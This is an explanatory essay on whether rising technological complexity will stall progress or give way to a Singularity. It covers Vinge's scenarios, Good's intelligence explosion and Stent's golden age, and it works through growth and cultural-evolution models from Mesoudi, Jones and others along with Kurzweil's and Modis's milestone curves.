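# Technological stagnation or a Singularity: whether rising complexity will bring progress to a standstill

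## What is the argument that complexity will bring progress to a halt?

Over the past few centuries, technology has improved fast enough for people to notice the change within a lifetime, but writers on the future disagree about whether that can continue. Some expect progress to speed up because machines will take over invention. Others expect it to level off. One of their arguments is that each generation of technology is more complex than the last, with more parts and more knowledge needed to build it. People can manage only so much complexity, so eventually nobody may be able to improve what already exists. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science and wrote science fiction, described both outcomes in a 1993 essay and in several talks between 2005 and 2007.

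In this argument, a technology's complexity means how many interacting parts and how much knowledge it involves. Complexity determines how hard the technology is to learn, change and maintain. The *complexity limit* is the level above which the available people and tools can no longer improve a technology. A society that had reached this limit in every technology would be at a *plateau*, where it would keep its technology working, perhaps for a very long time, without improving it.

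At a plateau, progress stops. In a slowdown it continues at a lower rate, and in a collapse people lose technology they once had. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys rises by 40% a year. A plateau would cut that growth to zero, while a slowdown might cut it to 4% a year, which would still multiply the computing power a dollar buys about fiftyfold over a century.

### Three curves for computer hardware

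Vinge tied these outcomes to hardware in April 2005, at the annual technical conference of USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems. In his abstract, *Possible Futures for Software* (2005), he wrote that nobody knows what software will be like in twenty years, but that a few variables will probably decide it, including hardware improvements and success at managing large projects. In his slides, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he warned against trusting any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. He preferred to work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of each.

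Computer hardware had by then improved exponentially for decades, a trend that engineers call Moore's law. Vinge asked what can happen to exponential growth in real life and built a scenario on each of three answers. (A fourth scenario, about ubiquitous law enforcement, has no hardware curve of its own.)

Growth can end in catastrophe if a single cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse attack, disables many semiconductor chips at once. This might happen because chips are everywhere and some are very similar. Vinge called this future "The Machines Stop". He doubted that software would cause it, as long as people kept using many different programs.

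Growth can also saturate, rising steeply and then flattening out. Vinge called this "Legacy Software Forever", and it is the future that the complexity argument predicts. Or growth can last at least long enough for people to create superhuman successors, and then the Singularity follows. All three curves look the same while growth continues, so extrapolating from past improvement cannot show which one a society is on.

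### How trouble with software could stop hardware

Vinge gave two possible causes for the flattening. Hardware engineers might run out of inventiveness, or programmers might be unable to manage complexity above a certain limit. The second could have wider effects, because physicists and materials scientists use computers in the research behind new chips. If software stopped improving, Vinge argued, that research would flounder and hardware would eventually level out too.

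In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge also described how market demand could bring progress to a halt. In his scenario, large software projects fail, so customers have no use for faster machines and manufacturers relax their schedules for improving them. Moore's law then fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research in materials science stagnates afterwards, partly because it lacks new computers to support it.

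The market route fails if someone finds a fairly simple program that keeps getting better with more hardware, because demand for hardware would then continue despite the failure of complicated software. The research route fails if scientists can design the next chip with the software they already have. Vinge expected memory chips and signal processors to keep improving after other hardware had stalled, because they consist of simple structures on a large scale.

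Vinge also put the trouble with software into a formula, as "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law". On this rule the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware under it, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory. Write *S* for software, *H* for hardware and *k* for a constant:

*S* = *k* log *H*

If *H* rises from a thousand to a million, *S* doubles. To double *S* again, *H* must reach a million million. Hardware that doubles every two years therefore adds a fixed amount to *S* every two years, so software improves linearly while hardware improves exponentially. Taken literally, the formula describes a slowdown, because *S* keeps rising as long as *H* does. It yields a plateau only if the trouble with software feeds back and stops the hardware from improving. The case for a standstill therefore depends mostly on this feedback,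 which Vinge argued for in a few lines of slides.

Vinge suggested that once progress flattened out, some programmers, perhaps naive ones, might be relieved to finally have time to do things right. But he thought their work would consist of digging through old programs or reinventing what those programs already did. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* is set thousands of years after progress levels off in this way, and in 2007 he sketched several possible histories of the millennia after such a leveling off.

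### The essay of 1993 and the intelligence explosion

Vinge had first described the two futures together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. Most of it is about the future in which progress continues. He predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The intelligence might be a computer, or a large network together with its users. It might also come from improving the human brain biologically, or from what he called intelligence amplification, which means joining people so closely to tools, networks and interfaces that the combination counts as superhuman.

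The Singularity, in Vinge's sense, is the change that follows when greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress. He expected progress to become much faster and to include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He took the word from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place at which the usual rules break down, but his use of it doesn't require anything to become infinite. Rapid change without superhuman intelligence would not qualify. Vinge thought it would give people a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

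The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind this process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

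In one passage of his essay, Vinge asked what the world would look like if no Singularity came. The philosophical arguments against machine minds might be right, or a single neuron might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Without a Singularity, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the complex design work that each new generation demands. They would have some very powerful hardware but be unable to push it further. This would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress".

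Good's explosion and this golden age both depend on whether machines can take over design. If they can, each generation of machines helps produce the next; otherwise, human designers face ever harder work while their abilities stay the same.

In 2003 Vinge added comments to a revised text of his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, and named what he thought was the strongest argument against a Singularity, one he believed he had missed in the original: people may build computers with enough raw power and still be unable to organise the parts to behave in a superhuman way. Engineers would attempt larger and larger software projects, and their methods would not be up to the task. In the same comment he offered Murphy's counterpoint, which he called "semi-whimsical". In the 1993 essay, the golden age came about because computers were too weak or because machines could not think at all, but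 under the 2003 argument it could come about even with good enough hardware. The 2005 USENIX talk used this later version.

### Gunther Stent's golden age

Vinge took the phrase "golden age" from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* appeared in 1969. Stent predicted a similar future for a very different reason. According to a review by Dickerson, a professor at Caltech, the book's central claim is that progress needs people with a "will to power", a drive to master the world around them. Insecurity produces that drive, but progress makes life secure. Parents who live in security pass less of the drive on to their children, so progress undermines itself. Stent traced the decline back to the nineteenth century and regarded the beatniks and hippies as its latest stage. He expected a few driven people to keep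 the economy running while everyone else enjoyed themselves.

Complexity has no part in that, but some of Stent's remarks on the sciences are closer to Vinge's argument. In Delbruck's summary, chemistry and biology have, or will soon have, no deep problems left. Physics has no natural end, but expense limits it, and it becomes less and less clear what physicists are ultimately trying to find out. Mathematics has no end either, but evolution may not have equipped the human brain to handle the mathematics of the future. This last point is about mental ability rather than motivation.

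According to Vinge, Stent said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his projections. In the magazine version of the essay, also titled *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that the best outcome he could imagine was a golden age that included progress, which he called "leaping Stent's barrier". Transhuman intelligence would more clearly overcome a limit on ability than a limit on desire, although a machine that never grew comfortable would overcome both.

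Dickerson was unconvinced, and one of his objections applies to more than Stent's argument. He imagined a Stone Age farming official who measures progress by the number of species people have domesticated. By that measure, progress stopped soon after the first successes with grasses, beans, dogs and goats. Meanwhile, surplus food from farming supported craftsmen, which led to cities and writing. Progress can continue in areas that a measure does not cover, so a plateau in chip speeds would not by itself show a general plateau. Dickerson's history also gives some support to the other side, because he noted that as late as 1700 most people, even in Europe, lived by a kind of peasant farming that an early Neolithic farmer would have recognised.

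### The symptoms Vinge said to watch for

Since he distrusted forecasts, Vinge told his audiences what they should expect to see if complexity was winning. His 2005 slides and his 2007 talk between them contain these signs:

- Software bloat. Programs grow and grow, with less and less payoff.
- Enormous project failures. By 2007 he was describing failures so deep that no amount of money could disguise them and the only option was to walk away.
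- Disasters in fully automatic systems. Human flight controllers occasionally run aircraft into each other, but a bug in an automatic system could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once.
- Edelson's law, which Vinge credited to Steve Edelson. If knowledge grows exponentially, so does the number of inventions that people could make but do not.
- Hardware levelling off, with simple and regular devices such as data storage the last to stall.
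- No change in how people make software. It remains a branch of engineering, in which someone plans a system and builds it step by step.

Some of these signs are better evidence than others. Failed projects were already easy to find in 2007. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted Vinge's talk, lists the FBI, air traffic control and the US tax service among his examples of costly systems that did not run. But big projects would also fail on the way to a Singularity, because people would keep attempting bigger ones. A ceiling on the size of successful projects would be much stronger evidence. Hardware that levels off is ambiguous too. If chips stop improving because transistors have reached a physical limit, programmers are not to blame, which is why Vinge's remark that Moore's law might fail with no physical barrier in view matters.

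Edelson's law is an odd item on the list because, if it is true, it points to a limit in people rather than in nature. Vinge attributed it to progress moving too fast for human minds to keep up. If the world were running out of things to discover, the stock of inventions still to make would be shrinking, not growing as the law claims. The law can't be checked directly, since nobody can count inventions that were never made.

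Vinge also described the opposite of the last sign. In the 2005 slides, he expected that software near a Singularity would come from biological methods, such as neural networks and simulated evolution, and that programming would become a matter of training or teaching. In his 2003 comments, he had named progress with such methods and progress on large software projects as two of the most important trends to watch.

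Vinge thought the Singularity more likely than stagnation, but he never treated stagnation as a remote possibility. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to a mailing list, he ranked first among the possible outcomes a very fast transition to superhuman intelligence, arising from networks of small processors. The second was that there would be no Singularity, "because we never figure out how to get beyond software engineering" and fail to manage complexity. At USENIX he called the Singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he said it was "not at all a sure thing" but still thought it likelier than any other future without a catastrophe. In a later interview with Richard Marshall, *time will tell*, he said his overall opinion had not changed much, except that he should have said in 1993 that an unrelated disaster, such as a large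 nuclear war, could derail the process.

### The argument as a set of premises

Vinge never laid the case for a plateau out step by step. Assembled from the essay and the talks, with the gaps filled in, it looks like this:

1. Technological progress adds complexity.
2. People's capacity to manage complexity has an upper bound.
3. Better tools and better organisation do not raise the bound fast enough to stay ahead of the added complexity.
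4. At the bound, all available effort goes into upkeep, that is, into preserving, teaching and repairing the technology that already exists.
5. Only greater-than-human intelligence can change this.

Therefore, unless such an intelligence arrives, progress ends in a plateau.

Premise 1 is plausible as a tendency. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves later made a similar claim about science, arguing that a natural system gets harder to understand the deeper one goes, which they called the "complexity brake". But the premise is not true of every improvement. Vinge himself makes an exception for memory chips, and a larger memory is mostly more of the same part.

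Premise 2 looks obvious for one person but much less so for a society, and the economist Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that humanity as a whole has no such limit. Even if there is a firm limit on what individuals can grasp, the argument still needs premise 3. If tools and institutions let each person do more with the same understanding, the limit rises, and the argument then depends on how fast it rises compared with complexity.

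Vinge gave the least support to premise 4, although it matters most for concluding that progress will halt rather than only slow down. He did not say that maintenance would take up all of everyone's time, and his relieved programmers seem to expect some time to spare. Progress could stop in two ways. People may be too busy maintaining systems to improve them, or they may have the time but find the systems beyond anyone's understanding. More workers would help with the first problem but might not help at all with the second.

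Premises 3 and 5 are also hard to reconcile. Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence, and he guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he is right, there is no sharp line between a better tool and a greater intelligence. A defender of the argument then has to explain why ordinary tools don't let people exceed the bound but a closer union of person and machine would.

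The argument also depends on timing, because a superhuman machine would be among the most complicated things ever built. If people reach the complexity limit before they can build one, they cannot use the only way out that premise 5 allows, which is what worried Vinge in 2003. If they build one first, the limit on human designers may no longer matter, and progress would depend on whether the machine has a limit of its own.

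## How could growing complexity stop progress instead of only slowing it?

If technology gets more complex with every improvement, progress might end, as Vinge's argument requires, or each improvement might just take longer than the last. Several researchers have written equations for how knowledge accumulates, and comparing them shows that progress stops when existing technology uses up a fixed supply of time or effort, leaving none for improving it. If new ideas only become harder to find, progress keeps slowing but never ends.

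### A ceiling on what each generation can learn

Every generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. Alex Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, asked what happens if this learning takes more time and effort as knowledge accumulates. His example was mathematics. Pupils in Britain learn arithmetic, which Babylonian scholars worked out around 2000 BC, between the ages of 5 and 7, calculus, which dates from the late 1600s, between 16 and 18, and measure theory, from around 1900, at 22 or later. If the amount to learn keeps growing but people don't live longer, they will eventually have no time left to discover anything.

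Mesoudi built two models of this. The simpler one extends a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which *N* people each try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount *α*. But their results vary, with a spread of *β*, so in a large population a few people end up better than the person they copied. If *z* is the population's average skill, it changes in each generation by

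Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

where *ε* is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. As long as the right-hand side is positive, skill rises by the same amount in every generation, without limit. Mesoudi changed one term. He made the loss proportional to the skill that people have to acquire, because complex knowledge takes longer to learn and leaves more room for mistakes:

Δ*z* = −*αz* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

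Now the loss grows with skill while the gain stays the same. The two cancel, and skill stops rising, at

*z* = (*β*/*α*)(*ε* + ln *N*)

With Mesoudi's values (100 people, *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.05), average skill rises by about 0.06 every generation forever in Henrich's version, but levels off at about 1.3 in Mesoudi's. Halving *α* would double this ceiling. The ceiling also rises with the logarithm of population, but so slowly that doubling it would take an increase from 100 people to almost 18,000. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, a population that kept growing by a fixed percentage would keep raising the ceiling, so the plateau depends on the population staying roughly the same size.

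People in this model never run out of time. After skill has levelled off, some of them still improve on what they learned, but their improvements only offset what others fail to learn.

Time does run out in Mesoudi's more detailed model, a computer simulation that tracks each person separately. Knowledge is a ladder of traits, such as techniques or theories, and nobody can learn a trait without knowing the one below it. Each rung has 100 possible traits. About half are useless, and a few are very good. Everyone has a lifetime budget of effort, *E*. People first copy the previous generation, at a cost of *c* per trait. They spend whatever is left on trying to discover a trait for the next rung, at a higher cost of *i* per attempt. The number of rungs a population can reach is then roughly

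(*E* − *i*)/*c*

With *E* = 1,000, *i* = 10 and *c* = 5, this comes to 198 rungs. Copying them all takes 990 units of effort, which leaves just enough for one attempt at something new.

A larger population helps here only up to a point. If people copy the best trait on each rung, the ceiling on total performance rises until there are about 100 people. Each rung also has about 100 possible traits, so by then somebody has probably found the best one. More people would not increase the amount one person can learn in a lifetime.

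The ceiling also depends on how people choose what to copy. It is higher when they copy the best trait on each rung than when they copy everything the most accomplished person knows, because even that person has some poor traits. When people copy everything from one person, making discovery easier can lower the ceiling. One person then invents several traits at once, good and bad, and later generations build on all of them and cannot go back to replace the bad ones. Vinge's programmers, who dig through old code in "Legacy Software Forever", would have a similar problem.

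Mesoudi also let both costs fall as knowledge grew, to represent better instruments and inventions like the printing press. Knowledge then grew slowly, sped up and finally flattened out. The formula above allows only 8 rungs at the starting costs of 100 for copying and 200 for discovery, but 999 when both costs are 1. Mesoudi set 1 as the lowest possible cost because knowledge would grow to infinity if learning cost nothing. The final ceiling follows from that minimum, so it is not independent evidence that progress must stop even if costs fall.

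The simulation's largest simplification, which Mesoudi acknowledged, is that it has only one ladder. In reality, people work on many technologies at once and often invent things by combining them. Everyone in the simulation also has to climb the whole ladder alone, which modern engineers don't do.

### An illustration with a fifty-year working life

An equation with invented numbers makes it easier to see what would raise such a ceiling. Let *K* be the number of units of knowledge a society has, and *T* the years a person can spend on learning and working. Each unit takes *c* years to learn. Someone who has learned everything has *T* − *cK* years left, and knowledge grows in proportion to that remainder:

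d*K*/d*t* = *a*(*T* − *cK*)

Progress stops at *K* = *T*/*c*, when learning what is already known takes all the time people have. If people have 50 years and each unit of knowledge takes a tenth of a year to learn, progress stops at 500 units. At 400 units, people still have ten years for new work, and at 490 they have one. The constant *a* measures how much people discover in that remaining time. If *a* were higher, people would approach 500 units sooner but could not get past that limit.

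André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, illustrate the same problem with a short story by Dino Buzzati. Gustave Eiffel asks his workers to keep building his tower higher, without limit. They climb it every morning and come down every night, until the climb takes up the whole working day and the tower stops growing. If they had also built a lift, they could have kept building.

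In the illustration, lowering *c* lifts the ceiling. Halving *c* to a twentieth of a year doubles the ceiling to 1,000 units. If teaching kept improving so that *c* fell towards zero, the ceiling would keep rising and knowledge could keep growing.

Suppose instead that *c* falls only because knowledge itself grows, as when a new theory makes older ones easier to learn. Whether progress stops then depends on how fast *c* falls. Suppose a unit takes a tenth of a year to learn when there are 100 units. If *c* halves each time knowledge quadruples, the total learning time still rises, and progress stops at 2,500 units, when learning takes all fifty years. If *c* halves each time knowledge doubles, learning everything always takes ten years. That leaves forty years for new work however much people know, so progress never stops.

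Knowledge sometimes becomes easier to learn. André and Baumard point out that Arabic numerals replaced Roman ones and are more useful without being harder to learn. People can also learn the current state of a subject without studying its whole history. A count of everything ever discovered therefore overstates what a newcomer has to learn.

Specialisation raises the ceiling more directly. If *n* specialists each learn a different part of what their society knows, the ceiling is *n* times as high, so ten specialists could reach 5,000 units. But they also have to work together. Suppose each must spend half a year of their career dealing with each of the others. Ten specialists would then reach 4,550 units and fifty would reach 12,750. With a hundred, coordination would take up 49.5 of each person's 50 years, and the ceiling would be back at 500. This assumption is harsh, because people in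 real organisations don't all have to deal with one another. But the example shows that dividing up knowledge removes the ceiling only if coordination continues to take little of each person's time.

People can also benefit from knowledge they never learn. A driver, for example, doesn't need to know how an engine works. As André and Baumard explain, farmers may need longer and longer training while food gets cheaper, because each farmer feeds more customers, who share the cost of the training.

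Their basic model has a ceiling that does not depend on population size, because a larger population produces more ideas but everyone then has more to learn. If the model also lets knowledge make people more productive or lead them to spend longer in training, growth can speed up and in principle continue forever. Some versions have two stable levels, and a society that starts with little knowledge gets stuck at the lower one. Such a society could be well below the limit of what people could manage, and something like a run of lucky discoveries could be enough to restart its progress.

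André and Baumard assume that people always divide their time in the best possible way, and their model leaves out chance, so it cannot show how often such a push would happen.

### When upkeep takes all the work

Upkeep leads to an equation of the same form. Let *W* be the number of people available for technical work and *m* the number needed to keep one system running. Improvement then depends on the people left over:

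d*K*/d*t* = *a*(*W* − *mK*)

Progress stops at *W*/*m* systems, when maintaining them takes every engineer. A society with a million engineers can maintain 50,000 systems if each needs twenty engineers, but it cannot build another. The fourth premise of the complexity argument describes this standstill.

More workers would help much more with maintenance than with learning. Engineers can share the maintenance of a system, so doubling their number doubles the ceiling. But every newcomer to a field has to learn it separately, however many others are studying it.

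Technology can also supply labour as well as using it up. If each system does the work of *v* engineers, the equation becomes

d*K*/d*t* = *a*(*W* + *vK* − *mK*)

With *v* = 10, the ceiling doubles to 100,000 systems. If *v* is 20 or more, there is no ceiling, because each system frees at least as many engineers as it occupies. So upkeep can stop progress only if the average system takes more technical work to maintain than it saves. That is possible, since people also want technology for their health or entertainment and will maintain it even if it saves engineers no time. But it requires more than complex systems needing a lot of maintenance.

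Forgetting has a similar effect to upkeep. The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers whether a fixed number of researchers could keep progress going by becoming ever more skilled. He writes a person's skill as *h*, the share of time spent learning as *u* and the rate at which skill is lost as *δ*:

d*h*/d*t* = *uh*^*ψ* − *δh*

If *ψ* is below 1, skill eventually stops growing, and more time in education only raises the level at which it stops. For growth to continue, *ψ* would have to be 1, meaning that children whose parents have twice as much skill learn twice as much per hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this.

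As technology uses more resources, a society may run out of them instead of settling at a stable plateau. Winters and Charbonneau (2025) simulated societies that could run out of resources in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*. They represented a society's technology as a string of ones and zeros and its needs as another, with longer strings standing for greater complexity. The better the two strings match, the more resources the society gets. The part of its technology that does not match uses up resources, and it uses more as complexity grows. Each society started with two-digit strings and a small reserve of resources. Both strings then changed step by step, partly at random and partly by selecting changes that improved the match.

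About 98% of the runs ended because the society had used up its resources and could no longer change anything. When selection was strongest, many societies survived but got stuck with strings of only about eleven digits. A small minority kept growing.

These results support the complexity argument less strongly than the 98% figure makes it seem. That figure averages many settings, including ones where almost every change was random, so it is not an estimate of the odds for a real society. The simulation also ends when resources run out, so it does not show whether the society would then remain stable or collapse. And complexity often helped societies, because one bad change does less damage to a long string than to a short one. In this model, technology that matches the society's needs takes no resources to maintain, however complex it is, which leaves out ordinary upkeep such as painting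 a well-designed bridge.

### When ideas get harder to find

Economists usually describe technological progress with an equation that has no learning time or upkeep in it. In the form that Jones uses, with a constant *s* added, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *s* *S*^*λ* *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology and *S* is the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output. The exponent *φ* is positive if past discoveries make researchers more productive and negative if they make new discoveries harder.

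With a fixed number of researchers, if *φ* is below 1, *A* eventually grows in proportion to *t*^(1/(1−*φ*)), where *t* is time. If *φ* is exactly 1, *A* grows at a constant percentage rate. If *φ* is above 1, *A* becomes infinite at a definite date. The table shows how long technology would take to double, and then double again, if it started out growing at 2% a year.

| *φ* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run result |
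|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 117 years | 933 years | 7,467 years | slows forever, no limit |
| 0 | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | slows forever, no limit |
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | slows forever, no limit |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years | infinite after 100 years |

None of these values gives a plateau. Even when *φ* is −2 and every discovery makes the next one much harder, the right-hand side of the equation stays above zero, so technology eventually passes any given level. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, complain that economists often overlook this. They quote a 1998 paper by Alwyn Young, who wrote that without strong enough spillovers from past research "the development of the economy grinds to a halt". They show that, with a constant population,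 a range of paths lies between exponential growth and stagnation, and many of them rise without limit.

The difference between slowing and stopping may matter less in practice than in mathematics. Jones considers a *φ* of about −2 roughly consistent with data for the whole US economy, if *λ* is 1. Each doubling would then take eight times as long as the one before, and after 10,000 years technology would be only about eight times as good as at the start. People living late in that period would find it hard to tell such slow progress from none. But for the density of computer chips, Jones's figures imply a *φ* of about 0.8, and each doubling would take only 15% longer than the last.

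These calculations all hold the number of researchers fixed. If it grows by a steady percentage *g* each year and *φ* is below 1, technology settles into exponential growth at a rate of *λg*/(1 − *φ*). Harder ideas lower the rate but do not bring it to zero. Jones shows that technology approaches a finite limit if the number of researchers shrinks exponentially, but a shortage of people causes that limit.

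Groth and colleagues think the explosive case, with *φ* above 1, can describe only a temporary phase, because no economy can produce an infinite amount. Such a phase would look like Good's intelligence explosion.

### What turns a slowdown into a plateau

The growth equation gives a plateau if some technology is lost each year. Suppose people forget or fail to maintain a fixed share *δ* of it:

d*A*/d*t* = *s* *S*^*λ* *A*^*φ* − *δA*

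If *φ* is below 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, losses grow faster than discoveries. Technology then settles at the level where the two are equal:

*A* = (*s* *S*^*λ*/*δ*)^(1/(1−*φ*))

When *φ* is 0, this equation has the same form as Mesoudi's simpler model, with a constant gain and a loss that rises with existing knowledge. When *φ* is 1, discoveries and losses grow together, so a large enough research effort can keep technology growing forever. Losses therefore stop progress only if ideas also get harder to find, at least in relative terms.

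People may also decide to stop doing research. Groth and colleagues examine an economy in which ideas get harder to find, the population is constant and a planner cares somewhat more about the present than the future. As technology advances, each researcher contributes less and less to future living standards. The planner eventually moves everyone from research into production, and consumption stops rising. If the planner gives future people the same weight as present ones, research and growth can continue.

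This resembles the market route to a standstill that Vinge described. Progress ends there because the people paying for research no longer find it worth the money, and harder ideas alone are again not enough to end it. Such a plateau would be easier to leave than one caused by a limit on human ability, since a change in priorities could restart research.

The growth equation leaves out the work of learning, which is central to Mesoudi's models. It counts researchers regardless of how much of their careers they spend learning, and it represents every kind of technology with a single number, *A*. An economist could include learning time by letting the effective number of researchers fall as *A* grows. If the effective number reached zero at some level of *A*, progress would stop there whatever the value of *φ*.

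### Researchers who have to keep up with each other

Researchers also spend time learning what their colleagues have just discovered. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models this with *N* researchers, each with a whole-number level of knowledge. At random moments, on average once per unit of time, each researcher either innovates, which raises their own level by one, or assimilates, which means copying somebody who knows more.

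In one version everybody knows who is ahead. Those at the front innovate, and everyone else copies them. Right after a discovery only one person is at the front, so the next action is almost certain to be a copy. As more people catch up, it becomes more likely that the next person to act is at the front and makes a new discovery. On average the whole community takes about √(*πN*/2) actions to move the front by one step. Since it takes *N* actions per unit of time, the front advances at a speed of about

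√(2*N*/*π*)

A hundred researchers advance about 8 steps per unit of time, and ten thousand advance about 80. A hundred times as many people therefore produce only ten times the progress, and progress per person falls by nine-tenths. Dividing the speed by *N* gives the share of actions that are innovations, which is about 8% in the smaller community and 0.8% in the larger one. (Nunn and colleagues print a share about 1.4 times as large, which does not match their formula for the speed.)

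In the other version, nobody knows who is ahead. Each researcher innovates with a fixed probability and otherwise copies a colleague picked at random, who may know less. Adding researchers still speeds up progress, but only up to a fixed limit, however many there are. With the best balance between innovating and copying, that limit is about 1.44 steps per unit of time by Nunn and colleagues' formula, compared with 1 for a single researcher who only innovates. The best balance shifts towards copying as the community grows. By their formulas, two researchers should spend about 95% of their actions innovating, and a very large community about 72%.

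Progress per researcher can therefore fall even though no discovery in the model is harder than the last. This makes the evidence on research productivity harder to interpret, because a fall in output per researcher could come from the size of the research community instead of the complexity of its subject. But the front never stops moving, and with a fixed number of researchers its average speed stays constant, so the model doesn't even produce a slowdown over time.

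Two of its assumptions explain why. Copying takes a single action, whether the researcher is one step behind or a thousand, so learning does not get harder as knowledge grows. The researchers also never retire, so no newcomer has to start from the beginning. In Mesoudi's simulation, by contrast, everyone has to put effort into learning each step, and every new generation starts from the beginning.

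## Do long-run records of complexity show a levelling-off?

Equations can show what would stop progress, but not whether it is stopping. To find out, some writers have listed the most important events since the Big Bang, or since people first used fire, and measured the time between them. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, concludes from such lists that change will keep accelerating. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, concludes from much the same lists that it is about to slow down. The lists cannot settle who is right, mainly because the two predictions begin to differ only around the present day.

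### How a list of events becomes a curve

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plotted how long ago each of a series of events in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales. About two billion years passed between the origin of life and the next event on his chart, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil found the same pattern when he combined fifteen lists of events, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and concluded that it did not depend on his choice of events.

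Kurzweil explains the pattern with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that each stage of evolution supplies more capable methods for creating the next, and he counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In the book he estimated that the pace of technical change was doubling every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Any single technology may flatten out, but he expects another to take over from it.

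The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose people remember one event from 10 years ago, one from 20, one from 40 and so on. The wait from each event to the next is always half the event's age, so the points form a perfect line even if important events have always happened at the same rate. The acceleration will also seem to peak on whatever date someone draws the chart.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's chronology in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* shows the gaps between notable events shrinking towards zero within a few decades, but he asks whether this is only a by-product of how people remember the past. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggests that societies may give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of history, which would explain why prophets so often think the end is near. The historian Henry Adams made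 a similar forecast in 1909, based partly on the growth of coal mining. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Modis's S-shaped curve

Kurzweil took some of his data from Modis, who had grouped events from thirteen sources into 28 milestones. They begin with the Big Bang and end with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates together to 1995. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, a paper that first appeared in 2022, explains how he turns these dates into a measure of complexity. He assumes that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then treats all 28 as equally important, so the complexity each one adds is simply one divided by the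 gap that follows it:

| Milestone | Approximate date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 316 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1777 | 123 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 | 0.020 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 0.022 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | unknown | unknown |

Modis's measure of "complexity" tracks how often major changes occur. It does not count the parts in a technology or the knowledge needed to build it, so a fall in the measure would not mean that technology was getting simpler.

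Modis fits two curves to the complexity values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about twice as much complexity as the last. The time between milestones therefore halves at each step, so infinitely many fit into a finite number of years. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis calculated that on this curve a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later.

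Modis's other curve is logistic. Logistic growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains, so the total rises slowly, speeds up and then flattens out at a ceiling. The amount added at each step follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when the total is halfway to the ceiling. The world reached that halfway point in the 1990s, according to Modis's fit.

The logistic curve puts the next five milestones at about 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515. The exponential curve puts them at 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis had seen nothing since 1995 comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and he took the exponential curve's five missing milestones as evidence against a coming Singularity.

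The missing milestones also count against Kurzweil's less extreme estimate. If the pace of change has doubled every decade since 1950, and one milestone of this size occurred between 1950 and 1995, about five more should have occurred by 2020. Kurzweil could reply that he counts smaller events, since his chart lists the personal computer and the web separately. In that case, the missing milestones show only that the two men use different standards for choosing milestones.

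Even if Modis is right, his curve predicts that progress will slow but not level off. Milestones keep occurring, but each of the later gaps between them is roughly twice as long as the one before.

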